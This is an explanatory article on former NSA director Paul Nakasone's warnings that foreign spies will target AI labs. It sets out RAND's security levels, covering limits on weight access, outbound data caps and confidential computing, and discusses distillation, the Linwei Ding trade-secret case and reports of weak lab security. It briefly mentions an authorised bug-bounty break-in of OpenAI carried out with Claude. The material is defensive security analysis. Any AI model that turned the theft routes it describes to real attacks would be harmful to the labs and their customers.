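# Paul Nakasone on protecting AI companies and their models from foreign intelligence services

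## Who is Paul Nakasone, and what could a spy steal from an AI company?

Paul Nakasone is a retired four-star US Army general. From May 2018 to February 2024 he led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks, and US Cyber Command, the military command that attacks and defends computer networks. In June 2024 he joined the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He argues that foreign intelligence services will try to steal intellectual property from American AI developers, and that companies and government must protect it together.

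Nakasone has said little in public on the subject, and most of it is general. When OpenAI announced his appointment, it listed what he would help protect. Commentators have offered their own guesses about why he is there.

### From the NSA to OpenAI's board

Nakasone was leading the Army's branch of Cyber Command when Donald Trump chose him for both posts in 2018, and he kept them when Joe Biden took office in 2021, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). During the first Trump administration, Cyber Command gained much more freedom to act against adversaries abroad. Nakasone calls the approach "persistent engagement", which means being active outside the United States every day. So he knows break-ins from both the intruder's side and the victim's. In September 2023, a few months before he retired, he announced the AI Security Center, an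 NSA unit that studies threats to AI systems and helps industry counter them.

In *Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat*, a spring 2025 interview with The Record, Nakasone said he spent about half his time as founding director of the Institute of National Security at Vanderbilt University. He spent the rest on OpenAI's board, public speaking and consulting. He said he had no relationship with the government then because he was in a cooling-off period.

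According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Nakasone has sat on two boards since the restructuring of October 2025: that of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and that of OpenAI Group, the company it controls. In 2024 he joined the Safety and Security Committee, which at the time made recommendations to the full board. The committee, chaired by the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, now reviews OpenAI's models and can require fixes or delays before a release, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). That article still listed Nakasone as a member in June 2026. As a director he can ask questions and vote, but he doesn't run OpenAI's security from day to day.

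He also has commercial interests in AI security. In December 2024 he joined the board of WitnessAI, a startup whose software lets companies see which AI tools their employees use and control what data they put into them. Axios (2024) reported that WitnessAI grew out of Ballistic Ventures, a venture capital firm that specialises in cybersecurity, and that Nakasone became a strategic adviser to Ballistic that summer. *Former NSA Chief Paul Nakasone* (Fitzgerald, 2026) still listed him on WitnessAI's board in May 2026. ExecutiveBiz reports that he also sits on the board of Neuberger Berman's mutual funds and advises Accrete, which sells AI agents for countering hostile influence campaigns.

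Someone with these positions stands to gain when executives worry about AI security, which is a reason to discount his warnings a little. His role at WitnessAI probably adds little to that concern, because the company's product guards what a customer's employees type into AI tools. When WitnessAI (2024) announced his appointment, its chief executive described the security of the models themselves as a different problem for the model providers to handle.

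### Why OpenAI appointed him, and who objected

On 13 June 2024, OpenAI gave two reasons for appointing Nakasone to its board (OpenAI, 2024). The first was its own security. The announcement listed what needs protecting: the supercomputers on which OpenAI trains its models, its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and the data that customers entrust to it. The second was the use of AI for defence, to detect and respond faster to attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. The list of what needs protecting is in the company's words. In his own statement in the announcement, Nakasone said OpenAI's mission fitted his values and his experience in public service, and he did not mention spies or theft.

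The timing suggests a less flattering reason for the appointment, which is that OpenAI may have wanted to repair its reputation. Seven months earlier, its board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days while most of the board left. Then a safety team broke up after several of its leaders quit, including Jan Leike, who criticised the company for putting speed ahead of safety. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* presented the appointment as part of an effort to win over sceptics. Appointing a respected general helps with that even if he doesn't change the company's security.

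The harshest attack came from Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013. He wrote on X the next day that there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, and he called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". In the same post, quoted in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision* (Roytburg, 2024), he told people never to trust OpenAI or its products. He apparently meant surveillance, though he offered no evidence that OpenAI had given user data to the NSA or planned to.

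The worry has some basis. People type things into ChatGPT that they would tell few others, and in February 2024 Nakasone had publicly urged Congress to renew expiring powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But a director doesn't normally handle customer records, and American agencies can already compel a company to hand over data by legal order. A board seat for the NSA's former director would be a conspicuous and roundabout way for the agency to get ChatGPT conversations. Such a seat might, however, make the board less inclined to fight those orders in court, and outsiders would have trouble seeing that.

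A more mundane suspicion is that OpenAI wanted government business. In January 2024 it dropped a ban on military uses from its usage policies, and later that year it partnered with Anduril, a defence company, on systems for countering drones. In November 2026 it hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Secretary of the Army two months before. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quoted Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who saw a trend of hiring senior officials to strengthen the company's business with government agencies. Lee was talking about Driscoll, and Rogelberg added Nakasone as an earlier case. The sequence fits the suspicion, but it is circumstantial. The business and security explanations could also both be true, since the same person can advise on guarding weights and reassure the Pentagon.

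Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, took the opposite view from Snowden. He told Axios that Nakasone was a "huge get" with plenty of other options, that nobody in the security community was more respected, and that he was realistic about China. Warner was endorsing Nakasone's competence, which Snowden hadn't disputed.

Nakasone told The Record that OpenAI's was the only board he really wanted to join after leaving government, because he thought the company was so important to the future of the country and of democracies. He said he brings the perspective of someone who ran the largest part of the US intelligence community, sat in meetings with national security leaders in Washington and managed large organisations. This doesn't quite answer the critics, because he describes familiarity with Washington as part of what he offers.

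### What there is to steal

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. They have several things that a foreign intelligence service might want, and these differ a good deal in how easy they are to steal and what a thief could do with them.

A model's weights are the obvious target. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them over weeks or months on many thousands of chips until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a set of files. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model without having paid for the training, and can retrain it fairly cheaply to remove its safety limits, such as a refusal to help with weapons. The lab still has its own copy, so no missing files would alert it to the theft.

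A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To run it, the thief needs chips with enough memory to hold all of it. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them can just about hold one copy. Serving many users, or running thousands of copies at once, takes a data centre. The thief also needs the software that runs the model, or engineers who can reconstruct it, because the weights are useless to anyone who doesn't know how the parts of the network fit together. The stolen model gets no updates, and the lab releases a successor within months, so the thief has to break in again or learn to build one.

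A spy could also steal algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building and training models, such as the design of the network or a way of keeping a very large training run stable. A thief can take them without stealing any weights. They are hard to protect because many would fit in a few pages or in a researcher's memory, and the researchers who use them every day have to know them. If a method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, a rival that learns it gets twice as much out of every chip on each later training run where the method still applies. But the rival has to do that training itself, with its own chips, data and skilled staff. A state with large data centres may therefore gain more in the long run from the secrets, while a small group with one server would gain far more from the weights.

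Training data is worth less to a thief than its volume suggests, since anyone can collect much of it from the public web. The valuable part is what the lab paid for, such as licensed collections, worked examples by experts, and practice tasks with a way to grade the answers. Stealing these saves money and time, but the thief still needs the chips and the methods to produce a model.

Customer data is different because it is useful immediately, without AI hardware. It includes conversations, uploaded documents and companies' source code, which an intelligence service can read itself or have a language model read. Nakasone says that Chinese hackers used such models with data they took from American telephone companies to pick out people worth targeting. This kind of theft mainly harms the lab's customers.

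The supercomputers on OpenAI's list are an exception, since no one is going to physically steal them. But an intruder could sabotage a training run on them or use them to reach the weights.

A developer can also get part of a model's value without breaking in, through distillation. It sends the stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which copies some of the stronger model's abilities. The developer needs a reasonable model to start from, chips to train it on, and enough accounts to ask all those questions before the lab notices the pattern and shuts them down. Better protection for the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because it uses only the model's answers, which the lab sells.

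### RAND's five security levels

Protecting weights from a foreign state is very different from protecting them from a hobbyist. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the strongest kind of operation that a lab at that level can probably defeat, and RAND gave rough sizes for those operations.

| Level | Attacker the lab can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
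|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and people who spray simple attacks at many targets | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who take opportunities as they come and put limited effort into any one target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
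| SL4 | Leading states' hacking and intelligence services, in their routine operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Foreign intelligence services, the attackers Nakasone warns about, appear at SL4. The same service can move to SL5 if it starts treating a lab as a national priority rather than one target among hundreds, and the budget in RAND's description then rises a hundredfold. SL3 also matters to his argument because it includes the insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. A foreign service can recruit or place such a person and skip much of the hacking.

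RAND designed its security scale for protecting model weights, so a lab could reach SL5, the highest level, and still lose an important training method when one of its researchers takes a job with a competitor.

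## Why does Nakasone expect foreign intelligence services to target AI companies?

Nakasone made his case across a speech he gave as NSA director in September 2023 and interviews after he retired. His overall argument is roughly that AI is the most disruptive technology of the period, and that the United States leads in it but could lose that lead. In his view, the country has to protect what its AI developers have made because its adversaries have been stealing American technology for decades, and China has become better at hacking than the others.

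### The argument and its premises

In The Record's *Nakasone on exploding pagers, life after the NSA*, an interview from about a week before the November 2024 election, Nakasone called AI the most disruptive technology of the present and near future and said America must stay ahead in it. If America came second, he said, its adversaries would use AI to monitor Americans and develop cyber weapons. He also said the country could deal with problems such as job losses and autonomous weapons as long as it led. He didn't explain why leading would help, and a country racing to stay ahead might well have less time for such problems. But his argument about theft depends only on the claim that a hostile state with the best AI would be dangerous, which few people dispute.

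Nakasone's premises about the American lead and about theft come from his 2023 speech at the National Press Club in Washington. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023) reports that he warned against taking the lead for granted. He said that adversaries who have stolen intellectual property for decades would "seek to co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it", which covers sabotage as well as theft. He added that the country must make sure malicious foreign actors can't steal its AI capabilities.

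Past espionage supports Nakasone's expectation. In 2012 Keith Alexander, who then ran the NSA, described China's theft of American intellectual property by hacking as "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". US officials have also concluded several times that China stole data on military aircraft. This doesn't prove that the same services are after AI, but they probably are unless they have a reason to leave it alone.

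Nakasone came to see China as a more capable adversary between his two interviews with The Record. In autumn 2024 he said China's special advantage was scale, calling it an adversary many times America's size "in quantity, but not necessarily in quality". By March 2025 he said China had eclipsed every other adversary in the scope and scale of its operations "and now the sophistication". He rated Russia's hackers as good, not great. In February 2025 he told a security conference that the United States was falling "increasingly behind" its adversaries in cyberspace, as reported in CyberScoop's *Former NSA, Cyber Command chief Paul Nakasone says U.S. falling behind*.

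To support this, he said that attackers now exploit flaws within five days of Microsoft's regular security updates, while the average business takes almost six months to notice an intruder and another two months to remove one. He gave no source for these figures, and a frontier lab ought to do better than the average business. If it didn't, an intruder could still be inside when the lab released its next model.

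In both interviews, Nakasone talks about protecting "intellectual property" but doesn't say whether he means model weights, algorithmic secrets or something else. He used the phrase about OpenAI in 2024 and about the whole country in 2025, when he listed it with personal data, the economy and national security as things Chinese hacking threatens. It was OpenAI, not Nakasone, that mentioned weights, when it appointed him. The Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) refers more specifically to securing AI models from theft and sabotage, but it was describing the findings of an NSA study, not quoting him.

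The US Army War College released a podcast featuring Nakasone on 31 August 2026. The college recorded it on 24 March 2025, according to its online journal, War Room, so it doesn't include his views on the events of 2026.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

To show what China can do, Nakasone usually cites two hacking campaigns that Western researchers call Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

In Volt Typhoon, Chinese hackers planted malicious code in the networks of American critical infrastructure, such as power and water utilities. Nakasone told The Record about Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people where the manager of the local utility had just found Chinese hackers in its systems. Nakasone concluded that the hackers were preparing to cause havoc during a future period of tension with the United States, because a water system holds no intelligence worth having. He said intruders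 who use stolen passwords are very hard to detect.

In the Salt Typhoon espionage campaign, hackers broke into American telephone companies and targeted political figures, the Justice Department and the FBI. Nakasone thinks they wanted to find out whom the United States had under surveillance, and therefore which Chinese spies it suspected.

Both campaigns are evidence that foreign hackers may be able to break into AI companies. The hackers got into telephone companies, which are large, employ security staff and have long known that foreign services want their data. At least some AI labs are probably not much harder to enter. But the hackers weren't after AI or any other commercial technology, and reading phone records is different from copying a terabyte of model weights out of a company that may be watching for large transfers.

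Other Chinese operations fit Nakasone's prediction better. Seth Jones heads the defence department at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In his July 2026 testimony to Congress, *25 Years After 9/11*, he said that Chinese organisations hack companies and universities so that China can skip the slow research and development behind new technologies. AI labs are an obvious target because research and development is most of what they do.

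### What Linwei Ding took from Google

In the clearest case of theft from an American AI developer, an employee took confidential documents without hacking. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of these documents to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer.

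The documents described the machinery on which Google trains and runs large models:

- the design of its Tensor Processing Units, which are Google's own AI chips, and of the systems it builds from them and from graphics chips
- a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines
- the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer

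While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then started a Chinese company himself. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, though the Justice Department's account doesn't mention model weights.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They pointed to his application for a government talent programme in Shanghai, where he wrote that he planned to help China catch up in computing power. They also argued that he meant to assist two state-controlled entities. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

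On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding for lack of evidence but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the reasons quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found that nothing at the trial had connected Ding's colleagues in China to the government or indicated that Ding meant to give officials any secrets. At most, Ding had formed an intent by late 2023 "to make money off the Chinese government".

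On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network and that he is appealing.

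The Ding case supports Nakasone on intellectual property and on the insider threat, since one employee copied secrets for about a year. It doesn't show a foreign intelligence service at work, but it suggests that China may not always need one. If Ding had built his supercomputer and sold computing time to state-controlled customers, the Chinese government would have benefited from Google's designs without recruiting anybody.

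In 2023, someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designs its AI, according to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article doesn't attribute the breach to any government.

### What officials and former officials say

The most specific official accusation is about distillation. In April 2026 the White House said it had information that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models' abilities on an industrial scale. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported such campaigns against their models, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. Those reports make the accusation fairly credible. But the people using these accounts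 are customers breaking the terms of service, and they may well be working for Chinese AI companies rather than intelligence services.

The public evidence about the spies themselves is mostly expert opinion. On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official under George W. Bush, testified that anyone working at China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that efforts to counter foreign spies had fallen far behind, partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that private companies were now among the main targets.

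The headline of Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) is stronger than the testimony in the article, which includes no new case of a spy in a lab. Cilluffo was reasoning from what a Chinese intelligence officer would want, much as Nakasone does. Their agreement lends their view some credibility because both have seen classified reports on Chinese spying, but it isn't independent evidence that the spying has happened.

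David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar case to the same committee in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. He called frontier labs "prime targets for foreign intelligence services" and compared them with the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies infiltrated. He pointed out that wartime Los Alamos was a closed site in the desert, while people at AI labs travel, publish and change jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more alarming version of the argument in 2024. Feith also cited the verdict against Ding for economic espionage, which no longer stands.

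The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that foreign intelligence services haven't stolen from AI companies. A lab may never notice that someone has copied its files. If it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence agency that identifies the thief may stay silent to protect its sources. Nakasone may know of operations he can't discuss, but outsiders can't weigh evidence they haven't seen, so they have to judge his prediction by the services' motives, abilities and past behaviour. Those are enough to make it likely, but a lab can't infer from them how often to expect such attacks or which of its secrets the attackers would target.

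### Is there still much worth stealing?

Some of the same facts can be used to argue against Nakasone. If Chinese developers can distil American models through ordinary accounts, breaking into the companies seems to offer little extra for the effort. Feith himself says that a rival might reproduce important capabilities this way without access to the weights. In March 2025, The Record asked Nakasone about DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that had released a strong reasoning model that January. He talked about where DeepSeek stores its users' data and about America's need for an AI strategy, but didn't mention distillation.

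A distilled model, however, is only a partial copy, and it doesn't reveal how the lab trained the original or what the lab's customers have uploaded. A thief who has the weights can also distil from them unobserved, with no limit on the number of questions. So distillation probably reduces the urgency of theft for a Chinese company that wants a decent product soon, but much less for an intelligence service that wants secrets.

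The other objection is that China is already close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, compared benchmark scores and found that the best model with freely downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In testimony to another House committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023 (Mahmood 2026). The gap has probably narrowed, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average over years and the other is for a single day.

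A three-month gap makes a stolen copy of a released model much less valuable, because anyone can wait and download a model about as good for free. It also counts against Nakasone's premises, since a thief gains less when the American lead is small. Still, getting a model three months early might be worth the price to a government. RAND estimated that a routine operation by a leading state costs up to $10 million, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The gap also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for hacking ability, which an intelligence service would care about more than most customers do.

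The Cipher Brief's article offers a better reply, that the labs' unreleased models are a more valuable target. Raschka compared public models, but the leading labs have stronger ones in-house. No one can distil those through a customer account, so a rival who wants them has to break in or recruit an insider. The article singles out models that help with AI research, because a thief could use them to build the next generation, not just match the current one. A lead of a few months would then matter much more than it does for an ordinary chatbot.

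Outsiders can't measure how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, so it is hard to say how much more valuable they are to a thief. Many also reach the public within months, which makes them less valuable to steal. The exceptions are models that a lab considers too dangerous to sell, and a hostile service would have the most reason to want those.

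## What protection does he say AI companies need, and do they have it?

Nakasone has published no detailed plan for protecting an AI lab. As NSA director, he promised AI developers intelligence about the spies who might target them, and since retiring he has given companies in general some rules for dealing with hackers. RAND (2024), the study that introduced the five security levels, is far more detailed, so it is a useful check on how much of the problem his advice covers.

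### Intelligence for AI developers

The AI Security Center is the closest Nakasone has come to a proposal specifically for AI developers. When he announced it in September 2023, he said it would help industry "understand the threats against their intellectual property" and work with companies to prevent those threats (Matishak, *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*). He put it inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and said it would also work with universities, the rest of the Defense Department and foreign partners.

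A lab can see attacks on its own network but not what the attackers are planning. The NSA may learn from intercepted messages that a hacking group has orders to go after AI companies, or which servers the group works from. If it passes on those servers' addresses, a lab can block them and search its records for past contact with them. This only helps against operations that the NSA has noticed, and the agency may hold back a warning that would reveal how it got the information.

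Preventing theft from AI companies was only part of the centre's job. Nakasone said its end goal was the secure use of AI in national security systems and among defence contractors, according to Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center*. His definition of AI security included keeping AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which would include stopping an attacker from corrupting a model's training data, even if nothing was stolen.

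The NSA had already given private companies this kind of help. Nakasone told the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 that the agency watched for foreign attempts to learn about companies' COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, according to Defense One's *National-security workforce needs young people, former NSA chief says*. AI labs are in a similar position, as private companies whose research foreign governments want. He also wants universities to join this close work, which he calls "radical partnerships", because he thinks they can do research faster. At DEF CON he was talking about national security in general, and it isn't obvious what a university would do for a lab's security beyond research and training staff.

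Another RAND study, on how to govern lab security, includes an option close to his, in which companies would regulate themselves and the government would help with standards, intelligence and technical expertise. Six large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, but they can't give each other classified intelligence. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, was still arguing in December 2026 that labs would benefit from classified threat assessments. So the sharing that Nakasone promised in 2023 probably still falls short of what the labs need.

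### Advice for companies in general

In May 2026 Nakasone spoke at a conference run by Secureframe, which sells compliance software. He told security leaders that adversaries were probably already in their networks undetected. As Fitzgerald reports, he said companies should first learn how their network is laid out and what data they hold, then buy the defences that do most to make them a harder target. His examples included scans for known flaws, a review of how staff log in remotely, and software that monitors laptops and servers for intruders. He also told them to practise responding to a break-in and to know which parts of the network they could switch off while continuing to operate.

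This advice is sensible, but none of it is specific to AI. A lab that followed it would at least know how many copies of its weights existed and where they were, which it has to know before it can guard them. The defences he named roughly match RAND's lists for SL1 and SL2, the two lowest security levels, but his warning about intruders is closer to SL3, where RAND tells labs to assume that attackers have access they shouldn't have. A lab that took the warning seriously would need much more than the defences he listed, though he didn't offer them as a plan for a lab.

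Incident response also helps a lab less than it helps a water utility. A utility loses little if it removes hackers before they do any damage, but a lab can't recover its weights once someone has copied them, so it has to stop the thief before the copying is complete.

Nakasone said that the average "breakout" time, the time an intruder takes to get from one machine to others, fell from about nine hours in 2018 to less than a minute in 2024. He gave no source, and less than a minute sounds more like the fastest case than the average. But if some intruders do move that fast, a lab can't count on its staff to react in time.

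### What RAND recommends for a lab

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. Most of the measures relevant to Nakasone's argument start at security level 3 (SL3).

A lab at that level keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make extra copies for their own use. This matters because a thief needs only the worst-protected copy. RAND also suggests limits on how many people can reach the weights:

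- 100 people who can run their own code on them, through a system that restricts how much data comes out
- 50 who can work with them directly on an isolated network
- 20 who can make copies

A foreign service could recruit or threaten any of these people, or steal their passwords. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab limits access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

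Most researchers need a model's outputs, not its weights, so RAND recommends that they work through a hardened interface, software that runs the model for them and makes the weights hard to copy. Such an interface is harder to design than it sounds, because if it includes a function that returns any single weight, someone could call that function a trillion times and rebuild the whole model. The restriction would also inconvenience researchers, because popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work inside need full access to the weights.

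To guard against insiders, RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, so that one bribed employee or stolen account can't change it alone. It also recommends background checks for all staff, new screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

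None of the starting points Nakasone gave in May 2026 deals with insiders. This is a little odd, since an insider, Edward Snowden, caused the NSA's best-known security failure.

RAND also tells labs to hire an elite outside team, give it the system's design, its code and an employee's login, and have it attack. The team can find routes that the lab's own engineers missed, and the login shows what a real insider could do. Nakasone expects language models to do much of this testing within a couple of years, and this is already starting to happen. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, notes that they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme. The break-in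 doesn't mean that they could have taken the weights, which ought to sit behind further barriers, but a foreign intelligence service can assign far more people to an attack.

RAND adds confidential computing at SL4. A lab can encrypt weights while it stores or moves them, but the chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the server can copy them then. With confidential computing, a sealed-off part of the chip holds the key, decrypts the weights and runs only approved code, which outputs nothing except the model's answers. Even the server's administrator can't read the weights. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was important, but in mid-2024 the technology for AI chips was still immature and didn't protect against physical attacks on the hardware.

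RAND concluded that no lab could reach SL5, its highest security level, in 2024, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. That supports Nakasone's case for partnership, at least at that level.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Another SL4 measure is to limit how much data can leave the place where the lab keeps its weights. RAND wants hardware, such as low-capacity cables, to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controls the software could remove any limit it enforces.

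Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, for a total of 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. An intruder could copy it in about 4.4 hours over a connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second. At one megabit per second, a thousandth of that speed, the copy would take about 185 days, and the lab would have a good chance of noticing.

However, RAND warns that a model still performs decently with four bits per weight instead of sixteen, so a thief may need to copy only half a terabyte. RAND's example of an SL4 limit is much stricter than one megabit per second. It allows no more than 5 per cent of the size of the weights to leave in a year, which for this model is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 kilobits per second.

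| Outbound limit | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Four-bit copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 25 kilobits per second (RAND's 5 per cent a year) | 20 years | 5 years |

But a lab also has to send answers to its customers. The strictest limit, 25 kilobits per second, allows about 3,000 characters, or roughly a page of text, each second, and one busy server can generate more than that. This may be why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they needn't interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to that work.

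A limit that applies only to researchers is easier to tolerate. At SL3, RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher about a gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 40 years to extract even the four-bit copy.

None of this stops an insider from carrying out a portable drive, because that doesn't involve the network. To prevent such theft, a lab at RAND's SL4 bans phones, laptops and USB sticks near the servers that hold the weights, and posts guards so that no one person or pair can get in without further approval. Encryption also helps, since a stolen drive is useless without the key.

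Limits on outbound data do even less to protect algorithmic secrets. A 20-page description of a training method might take up 100 kilobytes, which would take about half a minute to send over the 25-kilobit connection. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to such secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They found that secrets leak through casual conversations, conference talks and screens that other people can see. The specialists they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

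Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main proposal is to divide up the secrets so that each researcher knows only what the job requires. With strict divisions, Linwei Ding would probably have seen less of Google's technology. The measures at the highest level include travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. Researchers who can't discuss their work would make slower progress, and some would leave for a competitor with looser rules. The specialists disagreed about whether the protection is worth these drawbacks.

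### How secure the labs are

In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Rosen told the newspaper that the two companies were "not even fully" at that level. SL3 isn't enough to stop the foreign intelligence services Nakasone warns about.

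Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a weakness, because an outsider can't easily see how many people have access to the weights or how well the interfaces work. But in its August 2026 risk report, as Faisal describes it, Anthropic itself treats sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It adds that no frontier developer is secure against such attackers. So Anthropic may be at SL3 or just below it, but it has almost certainly not reached SL4. The evidence on OpenAI is thinner and comes mainly from the anonymous sources and Rosen.

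The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It describes a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when unauthorised people reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. RAND asks labs at SL3 to hold suppliers to the same security standards as themselves, and this contractor's access evidently wasn't secure enough, though reaching a model isn't the same as copying its weights.

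Data centres may take longer to fix. In 2025 TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a study by Edouard Harris and others, who thought intruders could steal models from the top existing AI data centres, and probably from those of OpenAI's Stargate project, then under construction. Harris warned that companies could end up with dozens of sites that they can't upgrade to the security they need. RAND likewise expected SL4 to require changes in how labs set up data centres, so a company that waits until it needs SL4 may find that its existing sites are unsuitable.

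Some labs have planned for higher security levels without firmly committing to them. In the version of Google DeepMind's safety framework that ailabwatch reviewed, the company recommended security at about SL4 only for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. Ailabwatch, a critic of the labs, pointed out that these were recommendations and that nobody outside the company could hold it to them.

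A likely reason for the delay is that a lab that tightens security alone risks falling behind its competitors. Rosen says better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what staff can see, all of which could slow the development of models. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA and later served as a deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "could do a lot more" and that someone should make them.

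### What OpenAI has done, and whether Nakasone had a part in it

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and, in August 2025, made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. OpenAI has also closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and it keeps private meeting rooms apart from public ones, with different entry rules. The company told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology, data and people as a matter of national importance.

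These measures guard against people who get inside the building, a threat that Nakasone's general advice leaves out. Constantin lists a bug in an OpenAI meeting room among the cases that have made state espionage a concern in Silicon Valley. A bug alone doesn't show who planted it, but it can pick up the kind of conversation through which algorithmic secrets leak. RAND recommends searching premises for unauthorised devices about once a month.

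The recruits could also help, because few people outside intelligence agencies and specialist security firms have hands-on experience of state hackers. RAND wants a security team to include at least one person with that experience at SL3 and at least ten at SL4. However, turnstiles and these recruits do little about a badly designed interface to the weights, so OpenAI could have both and still be at SL3.

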